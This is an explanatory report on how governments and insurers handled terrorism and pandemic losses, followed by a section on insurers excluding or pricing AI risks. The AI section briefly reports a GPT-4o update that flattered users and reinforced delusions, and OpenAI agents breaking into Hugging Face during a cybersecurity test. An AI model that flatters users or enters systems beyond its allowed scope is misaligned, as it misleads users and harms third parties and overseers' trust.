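Of these plans, only Zurich's specified a price, at 2 per cent of the cover per year. The restaurant would pay $2,100 a year for $105,000 of cover, out of an annual profit of $84,000. If a pandemic closed every restaurant once in 30 to 40 years, the break-even price would be 2.5 to 3.3 per cent, or up to $3,500 a year. Zurich's rate therefore looks too low to cover the losses, and its plan included a federal subsidy.

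Chubb's small-business premium would have covered only the insurer's 6 per cent share. At Zurich's rate, the restaurant would pay $126 a year for that share. McLaughlin (2020) told a House committee on Chubb's behalf that the government had to subsidise the premium because the potential losses made pandemics broadly uninsurable.

If a pandemic had used the government's whole $735 billion share once every 30 to 40 years, the government would have paid an average of $18 billion to $25 billion a year, and premiums would have covered none of it. GAO warns that when a programme undercharges, as federal flood insurance did for years, Congress may not see the cost until it has to pay claims.

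A flat price can also lead to adverse selection. Under the trade bodies' plan, an accountant who can work from home would pay the same rate as a restaurant, so the accountant may not join the pool.

Businesses may also wait to buy until an outbreak is in the news. The trade bodies would have required them to buy at least 90 days before an emergency declaration. President Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020, so under that rule a business would have needed cover by mid-December 2019, before the outbreak was publicly known.

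### British and European plans

In Britain, an industry group led by Stephen Catlin, who ran the insurer Convex, proposed a company called Pandemic Re. Like Pool Re, it would have collected premiums in advance and relied on a Treasury guarantee for the largest losses. The model fits pandemics less well than terrorism because Pool Re took three decades to build a £7.4 billion fund, even with few claims, and a national lockdown could empty such a fund within weeks. The government did not take up the idea.

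French insurers proposed a plan called CATEX in June 2020. Businesses would have received a fixed payment if the government closed them, and the cover would have come automatically with their fire insurance. Insurers and reinsurers would have borne up to €2 billion a year, and the state would have borne the rest through its own reinsurance company. Automatic cover would have kept low-risk businesses in the scheme, but it would have imposed a new charge on every insured business during a recession. Business groups objected, and the finance ministry dropped compulsory cover that December.

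The Swiss government worked on a scheme with insurers and abandoned it in March 2021, after finding too little support among businesses. The European Union's insurance supervisor had suggested combining private cover with national and European money, but this did not lead to a common fund.

In both France and Switzerland, insurers helped design a pandemic scheme, but the businesses it was meant to protect did not want to pay for it. This suggests that insurers were not the only obstacle to pandemic pools.

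### Three narrower British schemes

Britain did create temporary backstops for three markets in which a lack of insurance threatened to stop particular transactions.

The UK government's largest pandemic reinsurance scheme was for trade credit insurance, which pays a supplier when a customer fails to pay its bills. In spring 2020 insurers were preparing to cut this cover, and suppliers might then have demanded cash from shops and manufacturers that had none. The government agreed to reinsure up to £10 billion of losses from April 2020 to June 2021 in return for premiums from the insurers, and the main trade credit insurers joined. Business failures fell in 2020, largely because other government support kept companies going, so claims were far below the limit.

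Insurers had excluded COVID-19 from new film and television policies, and financiers would not back a production that one infected actor could halt. From 2020 a £500 million government fund compensated producers for delays and abandoned productions, up to £5 million each. Producers paid 1 per cent of their budget to join, and more than 1,000 productions joined before the scheme closed in 2022. Claims used only a small part of the fund.

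The third scheme, for live events, was much less popular, and few organisers bought cover. From September 2021, after most of that summer's festivals, the government reinsured up to about £800 million of cover for organisers whose events became illegal because of new COVID-19 restrictions. The cover cost 5 per cent of the insured amount. It did not pay if a performer fell ill, if social distancing reduced the audience or if tickets failed to sell.

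The price difference probably matters less than what each buyer got. The film scheme covered the event that producers and their financiers feared most, and it opened while productions were still halted. The events scheme covered a legal ban that looked increasingly unlikely by late 2021, when most adults had received a vaccine.

All three schemes were easier to build than a general pool because they covered a limited market for a limited time, so the government could cap its liability at hundreds of millions or billions of pounds. Their low cost is weak evidence that a pool for every business would also cost little, because Britain did not close its economy again after the live events scheme opened, and wider relief reduced the trade credit losses.

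### Why the broad plans failed

The 2020 bill died in committee. All 30 of its sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* (2020). The 2021 bill also failed. The Business Continuity Coalition (2022), which represents policyholders, was still asking for a programme in February 2022, but GAO found at the end of 2023 that Congress had enacted none of the proposals.

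The proposals would have done little for businesses that were already closed. The 2020 bill applied only to emergencies declared from January 2021, and Chubb's plan expressly excluded COVID-19. Owners needed money at once, and Congress supplied it through relief programmes. PropertyCasualty360's *Models for private-public commercial pandemic insurance* (2021) reports the Geneva Association's finding that most governments did the same.

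That relief also weakened demand for insurance against the next pandemic. A restaurant owner who received a forgivable federal loan in 2020 could reasonably expect another, and so would have little reason to pay $2,100 a year for insurance. GAO suggests denying relief to businesses that refuse insurance but doubts that Congress could hold to this during a pandemic, when it would mean letting uninsured restaurants fail after the government had ordered them to close.

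Pandemic cover might have sold poorly, even at a low price. A restaurant industry representative told GAO that many restaurants have such thin margins and so little cash that they would not buy cover even at a relatively affordable price. The American Academy of Actuaries warned that the 2020 bill could lead to expensive cover that few small businesses would buy. Most American businesses buy terrorism insurance, as supporters pointed out, but it adds only a few per cent to a premium, and many lenders require it.

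The greatest difficulty was that insurers could contribute so little. In Chubb's small-business plan, they would have borne at most $15 billion of $750 billion in the first year, or 2 per cent. Such a programme leaves taxpayers with nearly the same bill as relief does. It can still be worth having if it distributes the money better, which was the strongest argument for the plans. Congress wrote the relief programmes in a hurry, and the Small Business Administration estimated that about $36 billion in relief went out improperly, some of it through fraud. Rules agreed in advance would also let businesses know how much help they would get and plan around it.

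It is less clear that insurers would have run such a scheme well. They know how to measure lost income, but they told GAO that processing millions of claims quickly would be costly and difficult. Parametric payments would avoid much of that work, but they would also make insurers' skill in assessing losses largely unnecessary. A tax office with recent payroll records could make the same payments.

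The industry has since scaled back the idea. In February 2026 Schernberg concluded that a pandemic programme could at best give some businesses, mainly small ones, limited cash for a short period, such as three months. Insurers would sell the policies and handle the payments, but under most proposals they would bear between nothing and 5 per cent of the losses, perhaps rising to about 10 per cent after two decades. Most business interruption policies now exclude pandemics entirely, so a new programme would have to create the supply of cover and the demand for it almost from nothing.

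## Who paid, and why governments stepped in

In 2026 the American and British governments both backed terrorism insurance, but neither had made a lasting promise about the next pandemic. The table compares the four cases. For terrorism in Britain, the first event is the 1992 bombing of the Baltic Exchange.

| | Terrorism, US | Terrorism, Britain | Pandemic closures, US | Pandemic closures, Britain |
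|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had insurers foreseen the peril? | They knew of smaller attacks but charged little or nothing | They knew of the IRA's campaign and still covered terrorism as standard | Yes; drafters wrote a virus exclusion in 2006 | They covered disease, apparently with local outbreaks in mind |
| Who paid for the first event? | Insurers, with reinsurers bearing about two-thirds; taxpayers compensated victims | Insurers and reinsurers | Mostly taxpayers and the businesses themselves | Mostly taxpayers and the businesses; insurers at least £1.7bn |
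| Who would pay for the next? | Insurers, then the Treasury, then policyholders through a surcharge | Insurers, Pool Re and its reinsurers, then the Treasury through a loan | Businesses, unless Congress votes relief | Businesses, unless the government offers relief |
| What does the state charge? | Nothing in advance; up to 140% of its payments afterwards | Half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of its surplus | Nothing, since it promises nothing | Nothing, since its temporary schemes have closed |
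| Has anyone called on its promise? | No | No | There is none | Only on the temporary schemes |

Insurers had some warning of both perils, yet they seldom charged for either.

Schernberg found that none of the terrorism schemes in the Geneva Association's comparison, which also covered Australia, France and Germany, had ever drawn on its state guarantee.

### What taxpayers paid for COVID-19

Insurers paid about $32.5 billion for losses from the September 11 attacks, more than the $7 billion from the Victim Compensation Fund and the roughly $20 billion of federal aid to New York combined. In the pandemic, governments paid far more than insurers did.

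British insurers had paid £1.7 billion on business interruption claims by March 2023. The government's furlough scheme, which supported 11.7 million jobs, cost about £70 billion, or about £41 for every £1 insurers paid. Banks also lent businesses nearly £80 billion under state guarantees, which covered all of a bank's loss on the smallest loans and 80 per cent on most others. Firms had to repay these loans, and the state lost money only when they didn't, so the loan total is not directly comparable with insurance payments.

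Small firms borrowed about $800 billion under the American Paycheck Protection Program, and the government forgave most of it. These loans were more than 13 times the insured loss from September 11 in 2024 prices. *Supporting global recovery and resilience for customers and economies* (Lloyd's, 2020) cites an International Monetary Fund figure of $9 trillion for government support worldwide by May 2020. The world's non-life insurers and reinsurers together had about $2 trillion of assets.

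### Borrowing after a disaster

The economists Jaffee and Russell argued in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* that private catastrophe insurance fails mainly because insurers cannot arrange enough capital to pay for a very large loss. They considered uncertain odds and careless customers secondary causes.

A government can borrow the money after the disaster and repay it over decades. The insured cost of September 11 was $59 billion in 2024 prices. If the United States borrowed that sum at 4 per cent over 30 years, it would repay about $3.4 billion a year. It could raise this with a surcharge of about 1 per cent on the commercial premiums that the terrorism programme covers. The four largest relief programmes for small businesses cost $1.2 trillion. Borrowing that sum on the same terms would require about $69 billion a year, or a surcharge of 21 per cent.

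Jaffee and Russell (2007) concluded in *Terrorism Insurance: Rethinking the Government's Role* that insurers need loans after a disaster, not free reinsurance before it. Central banks lend to commercial banks in a panic, charging interest and setting strict conditions. A government could lend to insurers in the same way until they had rebuilt their capital. It would need to estimate only the chance that an insurer would fail to repay, not the chance of another attack.

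Events after 2001 fit this diagnosis fairly well. By March 2002 nine new insurers had set up in Bermuda. American property and casualty insurers increased their capital from $285 billion at the end of 2002 to $427 billion three years later, even though natural disasters in 2005 cost insurers almost three times as much as the attacks had.

Jaffee and Russell also noted that insurers' combined deductibles for 2007 were about $36 billion, roughly what they had paid for September 11. Insurers were therefore covering another attack of that size with almost no federal help, which suggested that they could manage it alone. The same comparison holds in 2026, when the industry retention is $58.7 billion. But the law requires insurers to offer this cover, and the Treasury still protects them from much larger losses. An attack could also fall heavily on a few insurers, whose losses would exceed their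 own deductibles long before the industry's total losses exceeded the combined deductibles.

Emergency loans would not have made pandemics insurable. Insurers that owed more than all their capital could never repay, and a lender would know this. The state's ability to borrow is a good reason for it to bear most of a pandemic's cost, but it can do so directly, as it did with furlough, without reinsuring anyone.

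Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law at Harvard, argues that after a disaster that hurts many people at once, a government may do well to spend less on public goods and more on those who have lost. Subsidising insurers' payouts does this because the state spends the money only if the disaster happens, whereas it spends the same amount on premium subsidies either way. By this reasoning, the federal share of a terrorism loss is well timed, but the premium subsidy in Zurich's pandemic plan was not.

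Government reinsurance shifts the risk of terrorism losses from property owners and insurers' shareholders to taxpayers. Jaffee and Russell quote the Congressional Budget Office's view that federal terrorism reinsurance costs about as much, in risk and uncertainty, as private reinsurance would.

### The charge for not knowing

Insurers also quote higher premiums when they don't know the odds. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reported three surveys that measured how much higher. In these surveys, people who set insurance prices priced hypothetical risks. The chance of a loss was well established in some versions and ambiguous in others, but the best estimate of that chance was the same.

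The first survey went to 1,165 members of an American actuarial society, and 463 gave valid answers. One question concerned a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each costing $100 to repair. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100, the expected cost is $1 a part. The table gives the median premium as a multiple of the expected cost.

| Chance of failure | Parts fail independently, chance known | Parts fail independently, chance ambiguous | All fail together, chance known | All fail together, chance ambiguous |
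|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Correlation alone hardly affected the price, perhaps because the total loss could not exceed $10 million. When the actuaries also lacked a firm probability, they charged 11 times the expected cost of a 1-in-100 failure, which would have been fair if the true chance were 11 per cent. They added much less for common failures than for rare ones, which matters here because catastrophes are rare.

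In the second survey, underwriters at 43 insurance companies returned 171 questionnaires. One risk was an underground tank of toxic chemicals with a 1 per cent chance of a leak causing $1 million in damage, so the expected loss was $10,000. The underwriters' average answers implied a premium of $17,500 when the chance and the damage were both well known. The premium rose to $27,000 when experts disagreed about the chance, to $24,400 when the damage could be anywhere between nothing and $2 million, and to $32,300 when both were uncertain.

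Reinsurers showed much the same pattern, but only 9 per cent of the 1,390 people approached gave valid answers, so the researchers also interviewed some reinsurers. If experts disagreed about the odds, or the risk was merely unfamiliar, reinsurers said they would probably sell cover and might charge more. If they thought they were missing important information, they tended to refuse at any price.

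These were answers to hypothetical questions, and only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version of the warranty. Real prices can move even further. Before September 11, O'Hare airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards, insurers offered it only $150 million, for $6.9 million a year. Each dollar of cover cost about 276 times as much as before. The new price would have been fair if the airport expected to lose the full insured amount once every 22 years. Scarce capital and a higher estimate of the danger must explain part of the increase.

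Some economists doubt that unknown odds are a serious obstacle to insurance. Jaffee, in *Commentary*, a published response to Cummins's paper, pointed out that insurers covered communications satellites from the first launch. Jaffee put more weight on managers' careers, because a manager who ruins an insurer by covering one catastrophe loses a job and a reputation, while the shareholders usually own many other companies. Swiss Re's behaviour also suggests that insurers can accept uncertain odds when they want to. Its chief executive told the Senate in 2004 that the company mostly avoided covering terrorism because it could not quantify the risk, yet in January 2005 a Swiss Re subsidiary sold bonds covering Californian earthquakes, whose probability is also very uncertain.

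If managers overcharge for uncertainty, a state could charge less and still break even on average, but it might underprice the risk because it does not know the odds either. The survey better supports limiting insurers' worst loss, as Kunreuther and colleagues suggested for earthquakes. That limit would give them less reason to charge for outcomes that might bankrupt them. Insurers could also save some money on their own, because an underwriter may add a margin for uncertainty without realising that the actuary has already added one.

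### Charging for help that will come anyway

Another argument for state insurance is that governments can be expected to help after a disaster whatever they say beforehand, so they might as well collect the money first. If the United States spent $1.2 trillion on small businesses in a pandemic every 30 to 40 years, the average cost would be $30 billion to $40 billion a year. Covering that would take a charge of about 9 to 12 per cent on commercial insurance premiums, which is heavy but not impossible.

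The charge has to be compulsory, or firms that expect relief will decline to pay. Schernberg reports that take-up is around 90 to 95 per cent in France, Spain and New Zealand, which automatically include disaster cover in ordinary policies. In California, where homeowners can refuse earthquake cover, fewer than 15 per cent have it through the state's scheme.

Jaffee opposed making Californians buy it, at least while scientists disagreed about the right price. In Jaffee's view, a government that forces people into a scheme implies that it will rescue the scheme if the money runs out, and it will face pressure to subsidise premiums. Consent is also a problem, because a compulsory charge on every business is close to a tax. French business groups objected to one in 2020, even though they had just seen what a pandemic could do.

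### Cheap cover and its side effects

The main objection to state reinsurance is that private insurers cannot compete with it, and Spain's experience strongly supports this. Most Spanish property policies carry a surcharge for "extraordinary" risks such as floods, earthquakes and terrorism, which goes to a public insurer called the Consorcio. According to WTW's *The Terrorism Pool Index 2026* (2026), an insurance broker's guide to these schemes, a private insurer may cover the same risks, but its customer must still pay the surcharge. In practice, private insurers don't offer the cover. France's state-backed reinsurer has about 90 per cent of the market for natural catastrophe reinsurance.

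New Zealand limits how much its public scheme pays on each home. After the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, private insurers paid about twice as much as the state. Private reinsurance has also grown under both the British and the American terrorism programmes. A state that sells cheap cover from the first dollar displaces private insurers, but one that covers only the highest losses may give them the confidence to insure the rest.

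Free reinsurance also gives most of its benefit to a few places. Jaffee and Russell cite Insurance Services Office estimates that the American programme reduced terrorism premiums in 2005 by 30 per cent in New York, Washington, San Francisco and Chicago, by 5 per cent in five other large cities, and not at all elsewhere. Two economists, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Deal, had predicted that ending the programme would double premiums and reduce national output by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. On the Insurance Services Office's figures, premiums would have risen by only about 40 per cent even in the four most exposed cities. Jaffee and Russell also objected that a higher premium moves money from one company's shareholders to another's and does not destroy it.

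The subsidy can weaken people's incentive to avoid danger. Schernberg cites research on Flood Re, a British scheme that has made insurance cheaper for homes at high risk of flooding since 2016. The scheme raised property values in risky areas and encouraged new building there, and fewer owners took up government help to protect their homes. This objection is much weaker for pandemics, because a café cannot move away from a virus and can do little to stop a government from closing it.

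Temporary schemes tend to last. The American flood programme dates from 1968, and Congress has renewed it 30 times since 2017. It still owes more than $20 billion, even after Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. The American terrorism programme was supposed to last three years. Jaffee and Russell rejected the common argument that a permanent threat requires a permanent subsidy. They argued that insurers with free reinsurance have no reason to look for another way to carry the risk.

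Britain closed its aviation war-risk scheme in 2002, its trade credit scheme in 2021 and its film fund in 2022. Each served a single market through an emergency that passed. A scheme is harder to end if its customers rely on it for routine business, as American property developers do.

Most of these objections are to free or underpriced cover for losses that insurers could bear themselves. They are much weaker against reasonably priced cover for extreme losses only.

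### Why terrorism got a lasting backstop and pandemics did not

The size of the loss was probably the most important difference between September 11 and COVID-19. American insurers and their reinsurers could pay for September 11 and survive, so Congress could leave them to cover most of the next loss and have the government cover only the part above that. In a pandemic, insurers could cover so little that the government would have to bear almost all of the loss. Under Chubb's plan for small businesses, insurers would have borne at most 2 per cent in the first year.

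Lenders also pushed for terrorism insurance, because a bomb, unlike a pandemic, can destroy the building that secures a loan. In Jaffee's example of lenders' influence, mortgage lenders in Florida require insurance against wind damage, so nearly all borrowers have it. Lenders in California do not require earthquake insurance, probably because earthquakes rarely do serious damage to detached wooden houses, and few homeowners buy it. Similarly, Britain's film fund, whose customers could not get finance without cover, was far more popular than its live events scheme.

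Policyholders formed coalitions for both terrorism and pandemic insurance. The property companies in the Coalition to Insure Against Terrorism had unusually strong reasons to organise because they borrow heavily. Jaffee and Russell explain that insurance lets a company borrow more safely and that American tax law favours debt, so companies with large debts suffer more than most when cover becomes more expensive or harder to get. But many of the restaurants that pandemic insurance would have helped did not expect to buy it.

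Insurers were more exposed to terrorism than to another pandemic. In 2002, many could not fully exclude terrorism from their policies and had lost their reinsurance, so they needed the government backstop themselves. After 2020, insurers could exclude pandemics from business interruption policies, and those that did had little to lose if the proposed pandemic pools were never created.

Relief then removed the remaining pressure for pandemic insurance. After September 11, Congress quickly helped airlines and victims, but it gave nothing to developers who could not insure new buildings. In 2020, it gave money to the businesses that might have campaigned for pandemic insurance. France also has a terrorism pool but no pandemic pool, which suggests that the pattern is not unique to American politics. The French example doesn't show which cause mattered most, because all of the causes were present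 at once.

### Insuring an event that nobody has named

Governments usually design these schemes to cover the peril that has just surprised them. Pool Re initially covered only fire and explosion, and the American programme left out domestic terrorism until 2007.

Spain's Consorcio covers more kinds of disaster, which spreads its risk. Terrorism accounted for only 3.3 per cent of what it paid between 1971 and 2024. Floods around Valencia in October 2024 cost it nearly €5 billion, about a third of its reserve, but it did not have to raise its rates. The Consorcio covers lost income only when there is physical damage, so it paid nothing to restaurants closed by lockdowns.

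In July 2020 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, proposed a way to escape this pattern called Black Swan Re, after the term for a rare and unexpected shock. According to Carrier Management, John Neal, who ran Lloyd's, worried that a scheme for pandemics alone would leave countries unprepared for whatever came next. Airmic, which represents British insurance buyers, welcomed the idea of covering more than pandemics.

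The Lloyd's paper *Open source frameworks for systemic risk* describes a possible scheme in which insurers would sell cover for income lost without property damage in any "systemic" event, meaning one that disrupts much of the economy. Insurers would keep part of the risk and pass the rest to an industry pool, and the government would pay once the pool was empty. Lloyd's examples included a pandemic, a cyberattack on power or telecommunications, a solar storm and a failure of food supplies. Lloyd's expected such events to cost trillions of dollars, so the government would bear nearly all of the loss in the scheme's early years.

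Such a scheme needs a trigger, a rule for deciding when it pays. Lloyd's suggested requiring both a specific event, such as a World Health Organization declaration or a set percentage fall in crop yields, and either a compulsory lockdown or a set percentage fall in economic activity. It left the percentages blank and acknowledged that choosing triggers would be complex.

Suppose the scheme simply paid whenever national output fell by 10 per cent. This threshold would separate the pandemic from the 2008–09 recession, because British output fell by about a quarter between February and April 2020 but by only about 6 per cent in the recession. However, if a solar storm stopped every business in a region that produces 8 per cent of national output, the scheme would pay none of them. A threshold of 5 per cent would cover them, but it would also have made the scheme pay for the recession.

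The other half of Lloyd's trigger would exclude recessions by requiring a specific event. But somebody would have to list the events in advance, and the scheme would not cover one that nobody had thought to list. Lloyd's also suggested starting with pandemics and adding other risks one at a time, which would be more practical but would produce another scheme that covers only named perils.

The alternative in Lloyd's paper is for the government to certify an event after it happens, as it does for terrorism. This avoids defining the event in advance, but businesses cannot know what their policies cover and insurers have no basis for setting a price. Ministers would also face enormous pressure to certify, without the description of a qualifying act that terrorism laws provide.

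Canada's government held exploratory talks with Lloyd's about a scheme of this kind, according to Life Insurance International. Britain has not adopted one. Insurers, too, have good reason to hesitate, because covering unnamed events means accepting the kind of ignorance that led reinsurers interviewed by Kunreuther and colleagues to refuse cover at any price. Lloyd's hoped insurers would take a larger share as they came to understand the risks better, but they cannot study an event that nobody has identified.

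## How insurers are withdrawing from AI risks

Most American business insurance still covered harm from AI in 2026, largely because insurers wrote the policies before anyone thought to exclude it. According to CSIS, many insurers are now securing the option to remove that cover. They are doing so before AI has cost them anything like what September 11 did, so in timing the AI exclusions resemble the virus exclusion of 2006 more than the terrorism exclusions of 2002.

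### Silent cover for AI

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as moving money or changing software, with little supervision. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to these agents was silent as of March 2026, meaning that policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded it. Most of it was in cyber, general liability, directors' liability and technology companies' professional liability policies.

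The figure, from the broker Aon, can only be rough because an insurer that never asked its customers about AI doesn't know how much AI risk it has taken on. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that some people in the industry think the warnings are overstated and point to AIUC's commercial interest.

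However, one in five insurance professionals surveyed by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re (2026) said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

Many customers assume they are covered. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, surveyed 600 people in six countries who help choose their companies' insurance. More than 60 per cent of those at medium and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code.

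Silent AI cover is harder to resolve than silent cyber cover. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that AI may be the cause of a loss, a tool used in it, the product that failed or only incidental. In 2024 criminals used faked video calls to persuade an employee of the engineering firm Arup to transfer about $25 million. Such a loss could fall under a crime policy, a cyber policy or cover for deception, and each insurer has a reason to say that another should pay.

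### Exclusions filed and exclusions in use

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also drafted the terrorism and virus exclusions, introduced optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or causes certain harms through its advertising. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. In April the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests. Berkshire Hathaway and Chubb were among the companies that won approval.

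Those numbers are for permissions to exclude AI and don't measure how many policies exclude it. An insurer still has to add the exclusion when a policy comes up for renewal, and it may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't. For years before COVID-19, Cincinnati could have used a virus exclusion but often left it out. Its parent company has now filed its own AI exclusions. *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026), from the trade publication Insurance Insider, found that a softening market for liability insurance was making insurers reluctant to exclude AI.

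Professional liability insurance has changed faster. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 insurers went from not mentioning AI in these policies to either explicitly covering it or excluding it entirely. For other policies, CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal.

Insurers have therefore prepared well to withdraw from AI risks but have not fully done so. The regulatory approvals would matter most after a large loss, because many primary insurers could then exclude AI as soon as each policy came up for renewal. After September 11, they had to wait for state regulators before they could exclude terrorism.

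It is less clear how much coverage the exclusions would remove. ISO's definition of generative AI includes any system that learns from data and can create content or responses. It doesn't single out agents, but most would fall within it because they run on such systems. Trout and colleagues would prefer separate definitions because agents, unlike simple chatbots, act on what they produce.

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how to put up scaffolding, and the scaffolding falls on a pedestrian. A general liability policy would normally cover the injury. If the policy excludes injuries "arising out of" generative AI, the insurer could refuse to pay, even though this kind of accident was a risk long before chatbots existed. As more routine work involves AI, the exclusion removes cover for more ordinary accidents.

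Insurers may also struggle to enforce an AI exclusion, because they normally have to prove that it applies. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) gives the example of a cyberattack in which nobody can tell whether the attacker used AI to write the malware.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80 per cent of the AI models that businesses build on. A fault in one of those models can therefore affect thousands of companies that have nothing else in common.

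Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for up to $5 million each, and 3,000 of them use the same model. A faulty update makes the model miscalculate prices, and one in ten of those 3,000 businesses loses $2 million before anyone notices. The insurer could easily have paid any one of these claims, but it receives 300 of them, for a total of $600 million. A lower limit on each policy would make the claims smaller but not reduce their number.

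Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times, in remarks that Leung and colleagues cite, that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at one company but cannot readily price a model developer's mistake that causes losses at many companies at once. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem for insurers, while much of the rest is familiar. A company that lies about what its AI can do, for example, commits a kind of wrong that insurers have long excluded.

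No fault of this kind has yet caused a major insured loss, but there have been small examples. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later because the model was flattering users and reinforcing some people's delusions. Researchers also found a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product.

Trout and colleagues give some reasons why losses might be less correlated than market shares suggest. Each developer runs several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup model from another developer. A backup works well when the main model stops responding, but it is less useful when that model keeps giving plausible but wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

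Insurers that sell AI cover currently limit their exposure to simultaneous losses by setting low policy limits and excluding large failures at the model's developer. A business can therefore buy a policy labelled AI insurance and still have no cover for a fault that affects many businesses at once. To apply the exclusion, someone must also work out whether the model or the customer's own settings caused the loss, which is often impossible without detailed logs.

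### Generative AI on Berliner's test

Jia and colleagues assessed generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for insurability. For each criterion, they rated whether generative AI poses minimal challenges, poses some challenges or violates insurability under traditional models.

| Criterion | Main concern about generative AI |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Without systematic testing, insurers cannot tell whether failures happen by chance |
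| Maximum possible loss | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | Fines and damage to reputation could make a typical incident expensive |
| Frequency | Insurers have little data, though losses should be frequent enough in the medium term |
| Information | Insurers struggle to check customers' AI systems and safeguards |
| Premium | Uncertainty raises prices, perhaps beyond what small firms can afford |
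| Cover limits | Insurers may be unwilling to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may conflict with social norms |
| Law | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

The criteria that received the worst rating are all actuarial, a group that makes up the first five in the table. CSIS lists three failures, which are maximum possible loss, frequency and information. It is inconsistent about the other six criteria, describing five as under strain in one place and all six in another.

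The exact count matters little, since Jia and colleagues call the ratings subjective and a single score for all generative AI hides large differences between uses. Some of the problems should ease with time, because claims will accumulate and audits can show insurers how a customer uses AI. But more claims data will not reduce the maximum loss, which will probably grow as businesses give AI agents more control.

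Even the claims data may be less useful than usual. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 500-fold over a three-year claims record. Cummins's warning about risks that shift within a year or two applies especially strongly here.

### Who bears the losses now

The largest developers cannot buy nearly as much insurance as they might need. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to about $300 million. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay five times that amount, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case, and CSIS reports that the company is paying from its own funds. EconoFact reports that some developers have considered setting aside investors' money for future claims.

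A developer could put such money into a captive insurer. This makes the reserve more formal and may give access to reinsurers. Without reinsurance, though, the captive holds only its owner's money, so it can't cover a loss bigger than the developer could pay itself.

Developers also limit what they owe through contracts. Jia and colleagues note that many software suppliers waive or limit their liability in their terms of service, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose a clinic pays $60,000 a year for an AI system that sorts patients by urgency, and patients harmed by the system's mistake win $3 million from the clinic. Under that limit, the clinic can recover only $60,000 from the supplier. If the clinic's own insurer has excluded AI, the clinic must pay the other $2.94 million itself, and if it goes bankrupt, the patients lose whatever it cannot pay.

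The patients never agreed to the supplier's cap, so they could sue the supplier directly. But they would have to show the supplier was at fault, and Insurance Insider found that early rulings were going against the businesses that use AI, not its developers. In one case, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misled.

Some victims are not customers of anyone involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. A company in that position has to pay to investigate the intrusion and secure its systems, and may lose business meanwhile. If it has a cyber policy that covers the attack, it can claim on that, and the insurer may then try to recover the money from OpenAI. Otherwise it has to negotiate with OpenAI or sue.

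If a victim sued and the case reached judgment, the ruling could also help later victims by settling what care a developer must take when it tests agents. Courts never issued such a ruling for airlines after September 11.

OpenAI can presumably afford to compensate one company for an intrusion. But if an accident injured thousands of outsiders and cost tens of billions of dollars, the victims would be competing for $300 million of insurance, assuming it covered the accident at all, and whatever the developer's other assets were worth by then. Beyond that, the developer would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court awarded.

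### The case that a market will form

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that the worry about AI insurance will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Existing liability policies already cover AI without mentioning it, and insurers have begun to sell small amounts of explicit cover. Cyber insurance started the same way, and Abraham and Sharkey say it is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. That figure is doubtful, since Trout and colleagues put worldwide premiums at about $16 billion, but the market is still large.

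Abraham and Sharkey also object to treating AI liability as a single problem. Courts and insurers can deal with injuries and property damage separately from, say, copyright claims. This is a good argument against calling AI as a whole uninsurable, since insurers have priced injury claims for generations and a broken leg costs about the same whether a person or a program caused the accident.

Recent products support their prediction. Leung and colleagues list 14 insurance products and endorsements that expressly cover AI. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy. Munich Re tested an AI tool for screening mortgages and then insured its performance. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create demand from companies that want to buy back the missing cover. If so, excluding AI from old policies may be a step towards charging properly for the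 risk.

In the Geneva Association's survey, more than two-thirds of respondents said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for insurance that covered generative AI. Jia and colleagues find this surprisingly high and advise caution. The pandemic proposals also showed that businesses that say they want insurance do not always buy it.

Insurers also do not always need a long record of claims. In the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear power stations estimated that a serious accident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report at the time put it at once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. The insurers had employed engineers and inspected the plants. AI insurers can similarly test a customer's system before they set a price.

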